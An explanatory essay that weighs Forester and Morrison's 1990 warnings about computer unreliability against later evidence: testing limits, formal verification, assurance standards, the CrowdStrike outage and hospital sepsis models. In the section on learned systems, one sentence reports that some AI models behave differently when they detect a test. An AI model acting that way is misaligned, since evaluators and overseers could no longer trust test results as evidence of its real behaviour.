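# Tom Forester and Perry Morrison's Warnings about Unreliable Computers, Compared with Later Evidence on AI Safety

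## What Forester and Morrison claimed, and how engineers replied in 1990

Tom Forester of Griffith University and Perry Morrison of the University of New England were academics in Australia who wrote about computers and society. Around 1990 they argued that digital computers are unreliable by nature and that people should keep them out of life-critical uses, where a computer failure can kill or injure someone. Airliners, air traffic control, radiation therapy and missile warning systems already used computers by then.

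Forester first wrote about the subject in two columns for the newspaper *The Australian*, "Programming or chaos" (4 April 1989) and "Death, injury and damage" (10 October 1989). In June 1990, he and Morrison published the full argument in the journal *Futures* as "Computer Unreliability and Social Vulnerability". Their book *Computer Ethics*, which has a chapter on unreliable computers, appeared the same year and had a second edition in 1994. Forester published his own essay, "Megatrends or Megamistakes?", in 1992. These works concern conventional software and the expert systems of the day, which apply rules taken from human specialists. They do not cover machine learning, in which engineers fit a system to data instead of writing its rules by hand.

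Within weeks of seeing the *Futures* article, engineers replied in RISKS Digest (1990), an electronic forum about computer hazards that Peter Neumann moderated for the Association for Computing Machinery. The most careful reply came from Pete Mellor of the Centre for Software Reliability at City University, London. On 31 August 1990 he posted a synopsis of the article, quoting its abstract and conclusion in full, and then a separate critique.

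### The argument

A digital computer moves through separate internal states, each of which depends on the one before. According to Mellor's synopsis, Forester and Morrison said that there are billions of these states and that each is a potential point of error. Once the machine enters a wrong state, everything it computes next starts from the mistake, and the whole system may fail completely, by stopping or behaving unpredictably, instead of getting gradually worse. Analogue devices represent quantities by something continuous, such as a voltage. They have infinitely many states, but they mostly slide from one to the next, and there are few situations in which they jump from working perfectly to not working at all.

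Most of this argument was already in an essay that Forester and Morrison cite, although they presented it as a departure from previous writers. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) observed that small changes in input always cause correspondingly small changes in output in systems described by continuous functions, but not necessarily in software. Computer hardware also has a great many states, but manufacturers build it from many copies of small circuits and can test a small circuit in every state it has. Programs lack this repetition. Parnas, who had spent years on software for military aircraft, was explaining his resignation from a Pentagon panel on the "Star Wars" missile shield, a system nobody could try out under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. He insisted that his conclusions rested on characteristics peculiar to that project. Forester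 and Morrison made the much broader claim that the same reasoning applies to every computer on which a life depends.

Their second reason was that nobody can test so many states. They considered a system that monitors 100 signals, each either on or off. The signals can combine in 2^100 ways, or about 1.27 × 10^30. Testing every combination at a million tests a second would take about 4 × 10^16 years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. Forester and Morrison then assumed 10^4 possible paths through the program, which brought the total to 1.27 × 10^34 internal states. Exhaustive testing, which means testing a system on every possible input or in every internal state, is therefore infeasible.

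Forester and Morrison argued that repair does not solve the problem, because attempts to fix a program often introduce new errors. They thought structured programming, better languages and version-tracking tools would help, but not by the order of magnitude required. Mathematical proof, they argued, worked only for small programs and took no account of situations that the specification had not foreseen. They saw some promise in a draft British defence standard of 1989 and thought the US Department of Defense was doing nothing similar. Nancy Leveson, an American specialist in software safety, replied the next day that a US military standard had required formal analysis of software safety since the early 1980s.

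So they recommended that nobody hand life-critical work to computers for now, and that people do so later "only if reliability improves dramatically". The abstract leaves out this condition, so anyone who read only the abstract would have taken the recommendation for a permanent ban. The condition also seems slightly at odds with the word "inherently". If computers are unreliable because they have discrete states, better methods won't change that, because all digital computers have discrete states. But Forester and Morrison also wrote that existing techniques do not "as yet" deliver reliable software, which is a claim about 1990. The most sensible reading is that discrete states make reliability hard to achieve and harder to demonstrate, but that better methods might still achieve it.

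### What the state count proves

Mellor thought Forester and Morrison were "on the side of the angels" but found their arithmetic unconvincing. Different inputs do not generally send a program down different paths. A program that sounds an alarm whenever any of the 100 signals comes on can treat all but one of the 1.27 × 10^30 combinations alike, so multiplying the combinations by an arbitrary 10^4 paths is invalid. The true figure might also be larger, because the state of a program includes how far it has got along a path. The problem, Mellor wrote, is that Forester and Morrison never define "internal state", so there is nothing definite to count.

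Exhaustive testing was still impossible, as everyone in the field already knew, and Mellor did not claim otherwise. But the number of tests required does not show whether a system is dangerous. The philosopher Walter Maner later illustrated this unintentionally in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* (1996). He calculated that a routine which accepts a 20-character name, a 20-character address and a 10-digit telephone number would need about 10^66 tests to cover every possible input. That is vastly more than the figure for 100 signals, even though the program is only an address form.

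What matters for safety is how often a system fails in the conditions it will actually meet. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its required function without failure for a given time under given conditions. Mellor pointed out that testers can estimate it from a realistic sample of inputs, but "*only if the target is not too high*". He thought no amount of testing could establish the extremely low failure rates that airliners require. On this view, the number of bugs matters less than how often they cause failures. Suppose one program has a hundred faults, each of which causes a failure once in a million hours, and another has a single fault that causes one every hundred hours. The first program will fail about once in ten thousand hours, a hundredth as often as the second.

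Forester and Morrison had cited Mellor for this idea and taken it as confirmation that programming was a "black art". Mellor saw no logical connection, since measuring failures is how a craft begins to turn into engineering. He conceded, however, that the measurements don't show in advance which design methods will produce reliable programs.

Mellor agreed with Forester and Morrison that attempts to remove faults have a high probability of introducing others. Robert L. Smith, a programmer who had dealt with thousands of bugs, disagreed. He held that a bug which is truly fixed stays fixed, and that software maintained by its original writers approaches faultlessness over time. Michael Tanner described in RISKS Digest (1990) how a second programmer finds a puzzling piece of code, tidies it away, and so removes the first programmer's repair. Andrew Koenig had often seen a bug correctly fixed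 but the wrong version of the program sent to the user. These accounts are recollections, not measurements, but they are compatible, because a correct fix lasts unless people later remove it or fail to deliver it. Smith allowed for this by limiting his claim about faultlessness to software maintained by its original writers.

### Do analogue machines fail more gently?

The argument relies heavily on a contrast with analogue devices, and the replies were more effective on this point. Martin Ewing, who ran a science and engineering computing facility at Yale, wrote that analogue controls suffer from drift with temperature, noise, unwanted oscillation, and circuits that saturate and lock up. Ewing added that a failed component can change the output as drastically as a digital failure might. Peter da Silva answered a claim that digital systems have inherently worse failures by asking, "Like the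 Tacoma Narrows bridge?", referring to a bridge with no computer that collapsed in the wind in 1940.

Parnas had been more guarded. He said that analogue components behave continuously "within a broad operating range", and that keeping them there takes careful design. Saturation and lock-up occur outside that range. So the contrast holds only for analogue systems that engineers understand well and operate within their limits. Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto added, in RISKS Digest (1990), that analogue systems were not always simple either. Concorde's engine computers were analogue, and their settings interacted, which made readjustment long and difficult. The Avro Arrow, a Canadian interceptor, had flown at twice the speed of sound under analogue electronic control in 1958.

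The point about digital failures still has some merit. Maner, who defended it, described a hospital in Washington, D.C., whose computer system counted the days since 1 January 1900 and stored the count in 16 bits, which allowed a maximum of 32,767. On 19 September 1989 the count reached 32,768. The entire system collapsed, and the staff had to work by hand for a long time. Maner noted that a car's odometer also runs out of digits and returns to zero, but this does not affect the brakes.

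This is total failure from a trivial cause, just as Forester and Morrison described it. But the odometer is also a counter with a fixed number of digits. The driver avoids the same failure because no other part of the car depends on the odometer, whereas the hospital's counter was tied into everything else. Designers have some control over such dependence. Martin Minow suggested on the forum that the real benefit of making part of a system analogue might be isolation, since engineers can then build and test that part separately, and that they could isolate digital parts in the same way. If so, some of the unreliability that Forester and Morrison attributed to computers themselves comes from how people put them together.

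### The cases

Forester and Morrison (1990) relied on a collection of incidents for evidence. *A insegurança do computador e a vulnerabilidade social*, a Portuguese translation that a Brazilian management journal published in 1991, lists some technical papers among its sources, including studies of medical devices and of computer error and nuclear war. A large share of the sources is journalism from *The Australian*, *The Guardian*, *The New York Times*, *Business Week* and *New Scientist*, together with items from the RISKS forum and its sister newsletter, which often passed on press reports. The book drew on similar material, and Thomas, in *Review of COMPUTER ETHICS*, admired its "wealth of data from conventional and other media".

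Mellor complained that many of the incidents had little to do with Forester and Morrison's main point, which was about design faults. Saboteurs had cut telephone cables in Sydney, a fire had struck a Tokyo telephone office, and someone at Exxon had overwritten files about the Alaskan oil spill. A failed chip had caused a false alert at the US Strategic Air Command in 1980. Mellor wanted the cases sorted by application, cause, effect and cost. He also pointed out that Forester and Morrison used "catastrophic" in two senses, sometimes for sudden, unpredictable failures and sometimes for failures with appalling consequences. Their argument about discrete states concerns only the sudden, unpredictable failures, many of which hurt nobody, while a gradual failure can kill.

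The Black Hawk helicopter was one of Forester and Morrison's two chief examples of total failure. *RISKS-FORUM Digest Volume 5 : Issue 56* (1987) had carried a newspaper investigation of it by Mark Thompson of the Knight-Ridder news service. Five of the US Army's Black Hawks had dived into the ground since 1982, killing 22 servicemen. Investigators told Thompson they believed radio waves from transmitters and radars had produced false commands in the aircraft. The Army officially attributed three of the crashes to mechanical causes and left the other two unsolved. It said there was no safety problem, although it had warned its pilots that flying near microwave antennas or shipboard radar could make the helicopter move without a command. The cause of the crashes was hard to establish because radio interference leaves no trace in the wreckage.

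By 1990, Forester and Morrison stated without doubt that investigators had eventually traced the crashes to interference, and Mellor accepted this. A magazine summary of their article then misreported five crashes with 22 deaths as 22 fatal crashes, and Morrison wrote to the forum to correct it.

Even if the investigators were right, the case gives little support to an argument about software. Thompson described wiring and the minute electric signals that work the movable rear wing and the hydraulics, but mentioned neither a computer nor a program. Mellor thought it "probably true" that only a digital control system would go wild in this way, but he offered no evidence. The Navy had also found a remedy that didn't require removing the electronics. It ordered its own version of the helicopter with heavy shielding, and its pilots could fly past radio towers unharmed.

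The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is a far better case. Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation of its accidents in 1993. According to a textbook from Cengage (2019), hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines, and six accidents with massive overdoses followed. *Software Can Kill*, a University of Washington course page, quotes an account of one accident from Leveson's later book *Safeware*. On 17 January 1987, a patient in Yakima was due to receive 86 rads in total. The console displayed "beam ready", the operator pressed the key, and the patient reported a burning sensation in his chest. He died in April of complications from the overdose.

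Software did contribute to deaths in the Therac-25 accidents, and the machine was in ordinary hospital use. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to prevent unsafe operation. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer gave software more of the responsibility for safety. The accidents are consistent with Forester and Morrison's conclusion that computers should not treat patients, but also with the narrower conclusion that a computer should not be the only safeguard between a patient and the beam.

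Julie Engle died after an automated dispensing machine prescribed an overdose of painkiller. Forester and Morrison called the machine a fairly simple artificial intelligence system, and asked what would happen with the really complex systems still to come. The case is weak support for a forecast about AI. Mellor's synopsis repeats the label without giving a reason, and describes nothing in the machine beyond ordinary programmed control. Forester and Morrison's sources also include a September 1987 item in *The Australian* headlined "Dispute over drug death". The item is probably about Engle, in which case the cause was disputed at the time.

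Forester and Morrison cited, as a minor example, the loss of the space probe Mariner 18, but NASA never launched a probe by that name; the Mariner series ended with Mariner 10 in 1973. Six years after they wrote, Maner attributed the loss to a missing "NOT" in a program. The story presumably has some real basis, but people copied it from list to list without checking the name. Neumann, who compiled the best-known list of such incidents, warned that some were well documented while others needed further study.

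A collection like this can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often, because newspapers report crashes and not the millions of uneventful hours needed to calculate a rate. One well-documented Therac-25 accident is enough to refute anybody who says that software cannot kill a hospital patient. The Therac-25 record comes closest to giving a rate, with an alarming six accidents among eleven machines, but it would also need the number of treatments. A list of computer failures also cannot show that the alternative is safer without a record of accidents involving whatever the computer replaced, which Forester and Morrison did not collect. Maner, who shared their view of how digital machines fail, assumed that rockets had been far more prone to certain classes of failure before computers guided them.

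### Compared with what?

David Gillespie pressed this point in RISKS Digest (1990), the day after Mellor's critique. He argued that the danger comes from the complexity of the task. Air traffic control is intricate whether it is done by computers, networks of relays, or people with spotting glasses. It may once have been safe without automation, but there were far fewer aircraft then, and it would probably have been safe with computers too. Gillespie said controllers adopted computers because people are even less reliable when a system becomes overwhelmingly large, and removing the computers would leave just as many aircraft to manage.

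Gillespie had no figures for the reliability of people either, so his claim that they do worse is as unsupported as the claim he was attacking. He also didn't address a possible answer, that society might fly fewer aircraft or decline to build some systems at all, though his own advice to use computers "without biting off more than we can chew" comes close to it. But he did identify what the recommendation left out, which is that a ban on computers makes people safer only if whatever replaces the computers fails less often, or less badly, at the same job.

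The scope of Forester and Morrison's ban depends on how "safety-critical" is defined. Mellor had described a safety-critical system as one whose failure results in catastrophe. Leveson objected that engineers seldom build anything in which a single failure leads straight to an accident, so almost nothing would meet this definition, not even the control system of a nuclear power plant. She had heard officials argue that air traffic control software was not safety-critical because it only gives information to a controller, who might notice an error. Leveson considered a system safety-critical if it can contribute to a hazard, such as two aircraft coming too close together, even if no accident follows. Under her definition, the ban would cover a large part of modern aviation and medicine.

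A week later Leveson questioned whether it makes sense to ask if one generic type of system is more reliable than another, since engineers can do the same job simply or absurdly with any kind of component. Her example was a Rube Goldberg pencil sharpener that uses a kite, a cage of moths, an opossum and a woodpecker, with a knife on hand in case the animals fall ill. It has many ways to fail, but because of the knife it may produce a sharp pencil more often than an ordinary sharpener would. Reliability therefore depends both on how often the parts fail and on what the designer has provided for when they do. A knife alone would be more reliable than either sharpener, but also more likely to cut someone.

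She thought the choice between analogue and digital mattered. Engineers reuse mechanical and analogue designs and perfect them over long periods, which removes design errors and shows how often and in what way the parts fail. Parts that wear out are fairly easy to guard against, usually with a spare. Design errors that produce wrong answers are much harder to guard against. They can cause silent failures, in which the system keeps running and gives wrong output with no sign of a fault. Forester and Morrison's emphasis on total failure draws attention away from this problem. Extra functions in software also seem to cost almost nothing, so customers demand more of them, which increases the chance of error.

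Leveson therefore preferred to build critical systems from components with known failure rates rather than ones that "MIGHT" fail less often, when she had no way to find out whether they did. This is a stronger case for caution than the one in *Futures*, because it requires only that nobody can yet tell whether computers fail more often than the machines or people they replace.

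## What testing, proof and safety standards can establish

Leveson's case for caution depends on what people can learn about a system before they rely on it. Forester and Morrison held that complex computer systems "can never be thoroughly tested before use". A short calculation about failure rates comes close to establishing this, although their count of internal states does not prove it, for the reasons Mellor gave.

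### How long a test has to run

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). That chance is below 5% when λ is more than about 3/T, so after T hours without a failure, testers can rule out any higher rate with 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10^9 hours, they need about 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, which would take some 342,000 years with one copy of the system or 342 years with a thousand copies running at once.

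Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cited a requirement that airliner systems have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour, and showed that it is less extravagant than it looks. If a thousand aircraft fly for 30 years with a system that just meets the requirement, there is about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many such systems.

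Bev Littlewood, who worked at the same centre as Mellor, and Lorenzo Strigini argued that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system, and then sees it run for some time without failing, should give even odds that it will run for as long again. Even odds of 10^9 hours without failure therefore require 10^9 hours of failure-free testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a stricter target, a 10^-9 chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testing would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with ten thousand.

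These figures rest on assumptions that mostly make testing look easier than it is. They assume a constant failure rate, but Butler and Finelli noted that the tester needs even more data if the rate varies during a flight. They also assume that test conditions match real use, though a program that is reliable for one user may not be for another. Finally, they assume that the software doesn't change. A repair can add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except another long test run.

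One shortcut engineers have used is to track how a program's failure rate falls as they remove bugs, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend held, the program would reach the airliner target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years. Testing first reveals the bugs that cause frequent failures, leaving those that rarely cause any. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini mention, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

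Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. This helps, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently. If each version failed once in a million runs, independence would mean that two failed together only about three times in 10^12 runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each and found far more shared failures than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for all programmers to handle.

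A system that acts rarely and that engineers can test quickly is an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. The results then depend on the accuracy of the simulator and of whatever mechanism decides whether each answer was right.

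Testing can also establish lower levels of reliability. Thirty thousand hours without failure can show a failure rate below one in ten thousand hours, and a hundred copies running at once can accumulate them in under two weeks. That may be enough for a life-critical use if the alternative is poor. For example, Littlewood and Strigini noted that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk because human surgeons fail fairly often. So Forester and Morrison's claim holds for the most demanding uses but not for life-critical uses in general. Even where it holds, a system may still be reliable. American telephone switches, which contain complex software, reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, though nobody could have known in advance that they would do so well.

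Littlewood and Strigini argued that replacing the software with hardware would not help much either if the hardware had to do an equally complicated job, since design faults come with complexity. They did accept one part of the argument about discrete states. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal one. Software usually has no measure of stress comparable to load, so engineers can't overload it in a test and infer that it will be safe in ordinary use.

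### Proof, and what it is a proof of

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program satisfies a written specification. One proof can cover every input, which avoids the waiting that testing requires.

In 1990 the evidence supported Forester and Morrison's view that proof worked only for small programs. Britain's Ministry of Defence had developed Viper, a microprocessor for safety-critical work that its promoters described as formally verified. That July, RISKS Digest carried a *Computer Weekly* report that Viper's first commercial user, an Adelaide company developing a railway crossing control system, was threatening legal action. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University had called the claim of formal verification misleading, and consultants to NASA had concluded that "Viper has not been formally verified". The ministry said it knew of no Viper chip that had failed.

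Programmers have since verified much larger programs. CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, has about 10,000 lines of C. Verifying it took roughly 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines of proof, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026). In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, announced a further proof that the kernel stops programs on a common type of processor from learning each other's information without permission.

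The obstacle to proving software correct was the labour of writing ten lines of proof for each line of code, and AI is removing much of that work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The next month, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) described how Google DeepMind's agents had written over three million lines of proof for the core cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal, down to the machine instructions. Coding agents also rebuilt CompCert in another proof language in six weeks, according to *CompCert4Lean* (2026). The objection that proof works only for small programs was fair in 1990 but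 no longer is, although *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in software security, still counts large code bases as an open problem. It also describes proofs for over a hundred libraries that show only that the code won't crash on inputs of bounded size.

Their other objection, that a specification leaves out whatever its writers did not foresee, has held up much better. If the specification for the Washington hospital's computer had called for a 16-bit count of days, a proof would have succeeded and the system would still have collapsed on the same morning. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and somebody still has to judge whether that description matches the world.

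AI can write the specification as well as the proof, which adds a new way to get the specification wrong. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) gives the example of a condition defined as true for every number. Any program meets it, and the checker accepts the proof. Even a sound proof covers only what its writers modelled. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher describes feeding masses of odd inputs to a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The researcher found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The bug was in the supporting software of the proof language Lean, which the proof did not cover. *SoK* reports that failures in verified systems have mostly occurred where verified code meets unverified code.

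Proof works best alongside tests. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an AI agent wrote security software whose code was assumed to be unreliable. A prover excluded whole classes of defect. The software was then tested against known answers and other people's implementations, and for timing leaks, to find faults that proof could not cover.

### Systems without a full specification

Machine learning makes the specification problem worse. Engineers train a pedestrian detector on labelled pictures because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. The pictures serve as the specification, but they can't cover every case, so engineers often have no complete specification against which to prove the system correct.

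Researchers can still prove partial properties of neural networks, and the best results come from small networks whose inputs have a plain meaning. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has 300 internal units and takes five numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. An engineer can specify that when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network must never advise that there is no conflict. Each unit is either on or off, which allows up to 2^300 combinations, far more than in Forester and Morrison's example. The verifier calculates limits on the values each unit can take, which lets it rule out large groups of combinations without trying them one by one.

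For images, the usual property is more modest. The verifier takes one picture and proves that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A leading tool, α,β-CROWN, won the annual international competition for neural-network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2025, and its developers say it can handle image networks with millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Large language models have thousands of times more. The proof also doesn't cover any other picture or establish that the network's original answer was right.

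Testers can still apply the 3/T rule to a learned system without examining its internal workings, but they have to count test time from zero after each retraining, and the test conditions still have to match real use. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so their test results may not reflect how they behave in real use.

### Assurance instead of a ban

If nobody can demonstrate that a system is as reliable as required, society can refuse to use it, accept a lower target, or use it with limited confidence. Littlewood and Strigini set out these choices and regarded accepting a lower target as a political decision about risk. Forester and Morrison chose refusal, whereas regulators relied on assurance, which is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Much of that evidence concerns how developers built the system.

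Aviation is the clearest case. The 10^-9 target that Littlewood and Strigini cited excluded software faults. For software, developers instead follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that grades programs by the harm a failure could do. At the highest grade, they must meet 71 objectives, including tracing each requirement to the code and each piece of code back to a requirement, and showing that tests based on the requirements exercised the code's decisions. The standard offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of development, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

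Littlewood and Strigini thought this evasive. In their summary, the previous edition, DO-178B, required a very low failure probability but, because nobody could prove it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some readers called that a caricature. Others used the same arithmetic to defend the standard, since it could not reasonably require the impossible. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini's main complaint was that the industry had not collected evidence of how well its recommended practices worked. Without that evidence, a careful process gives reason to expect fewer faults but doesn't establish a failure rate.

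Learned components fit DO-178C badly. Nobody can trace one of a network's million parameters to a requirement. An inspector learns little from measuring how much of the code the tests exercised, because a single picture may run nearly every line. The data matters most, but the standard's objectives were not designed to examine it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing an alternative called learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, then show that the data cover those conditions and that the trained model still performs on data it has not seen. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on this approach in March 2024 and began consulting on formal proposals in November 2025. At that time the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still drafting their joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Its first edition was meant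 for models that stop learning before they enter service. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles and calls for an explicit safety argument. However, it is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO must review within three years.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that it has to start with an explicit claim because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

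Developers of a camera system that triggers a car's brakes might claim that, in daylight on city streets at up to 50 km/h, it misses a pedestrian in the car's path no more than once in 10,000 encounters. A miss means reporting the person too late for the car to stop. By the same rule of three, the developers need 30,000 separate encounters without a miss. Thirty thousand frames of one man crossing the road would count as one encounter. They also need evidence that the labels are right, that the car runs the version they tested, that the system switches itself off outside its stated conditions, and that the brakes respond in time.

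The weakest step is the inference from the recorded encounters to the ones the car will meet. Suppose one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair. The recordings will include about 30 wheelchair users, and detecting all 30 shows only that the detector misses fewer than about one in ten of them. The overall claim could still be true if the detector missed wheelchair users a thousand times as often as the claimed rate. The developers could fix this gap by recording many more wheelchair users, but that wouldn't fix the gaps they haven't thought of. They could add radar, but then they would have to show that the camera and the radar don't fail on the same people. Knight and Leveson found the same difficulty with separately written programs.

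### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of this into legal duties. Suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems will have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and provide for human oversight, though how well oversight works depends on the people doing it. These duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Cars and aircraft remain under their own regulations, so the duties do not apply to them directly.

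Forester and Morrison also complained that companies sell software without guarantees. In 1990 a British working party under the philosopher Margaret Boden proposed a remedy for knowledge-based systems, which include expert systems. According to a summary in RISKS Digest, it wanted the law to make vendors of these systems insure against users' claims for damages.

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 partly answers the complaint. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect kills or injures someone, damages their property or destroys their personal data, the manufacturer is liable even if it was not negligent, and a disclaimer in the licence does not remove that liability. Courts may presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. EU countries must put the directive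 into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company.

The directive still does not guarantee that software works. It does not cover programs that merely do their job badly, or purely financial losses, and it imposes no duty to insure. A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. This may be easy to show for a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running.

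## The record of computers and AI in life-critical use

Wide use of a program exposes faults that testing misses. A fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years of running on one machine would cause one about every five hours on 8.5 million machines. But wide use also means that a single mistake can affect all its users at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

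### A total failure

The update contained new rules for spotting attacks. CrowdStrike's analysis found that the rules could refer to 21 items of data, while the program that applied them supplied only 20. Earlier rules had never used the 21st item, so neither tests nor months of use had exposed the mismatch. When the new rules referred to it, the program read past the end of its allotted memory. Windows can normally close a program that does this and keep running, but CrowdStrike's program ran in the core of the operating system, so its failure crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many machines were crashing each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand.

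Tully and colleagues, in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could check. They measured which services went offline but did not measure harm to patients. On the day of the outage, Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, called off all non-urgent operations and appointments. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

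Forester and Morrison said computers fail this way, with a trivial error causing a complete collapse. But a ban on life-critical uses might not have prevented this failure. The airlines lost the computers that assign crews and check in passengers, while aircraft already in the air kept flying. Few people would have called a hospital's office PCs life-critical before that morning, although some would meet Leveson's broader definition, which covers anything that can contribute to a hazard.

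### A silent failure

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which compared its scores with the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. The model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients, and only 12% of those flagged had sepsis. It caught 33% of sepsis cases. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 whom doctors had not already treated in good time.

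The model produced plausible scores on schedule, so nothing looked like a malfunction, and staff could not tell a bad score from a good one by looking at it. The model also counted antibiotic orders as a sign of risk, so its scores depended partly on decisions by the doctors it was supposed to warn. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy was 87% over the whole hospital stay, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures probably measure how well the model ranked patients by risk, where guessing would score 50%.

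In 2022, Epic released a revised sepsis model that each hospital can tune to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the site, compared with 65% to 84% for the original model.

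That is a real improvement, but sepsis is uncommon enough that false alarms still outnumber correct ones. If Michigan sets the alert level to catch 60% of cases, about 41 patients in 1,000 visits will develop sepsis, and the model will flag 25 of them and miss 16. It will also flag about 160 patients without sepsis. These figures leave out the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available.

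The alert level that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients, and the software would not have shown that this was happening.

Definitions of sepsis differ, so even the correct answers used to test a model are open to dispute. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised model at Mass General Brigham without showing its scores to staff. Among the same 198,494 visits, they counted 5,832 cases of sepsis by the definition researchers prefer and 2,366 by one based on US hospital quality reporting. On the researchers' definition, the model's ranking score was 89%, but it fell to 75% on predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor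 suspects sepsis. Wong and colleagues found only a slight fall in a similar check, so hospitals can't assume either result.

Learned systems can do better than this. Johns Hopkins University developed a sepsis warning system called TREWS, and a study of it covered more than 590,000 patient visits. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The study did not assign quick responses at random, so part of the difference may reflect which patients and wards got them.

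### How a learned system gets worse

A model can also pass a good test and become less accurate afterwards. During training, it learns how strongly signs such as a fever and a fast pulse were associated with sepsis in a hospital's past patients, and it stores this as a fixed set of numbers. Those numbers become outdated if the hospital later admits different people, changes a laboratory test or starts treating patients earlier, because the relationship changes.

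This happened to the original Epic model in 2020. Wong and other colleagues found that the share of patients who triggered an alert at 24 US hospitals rose from 9% to 21% as COVID-19 arrived. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off. Staff noticed the problem because the alerts multiplied, but they would have seen no such sign if the pandemic had made the model miss more cases instead.

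The only sure way to check predictions is to compare them with what later happens to patients, but treatment can change what happens. If a doctor acts on an alert and prevents sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. Dutta and colleagues found no decline, but they watched for less than six months.

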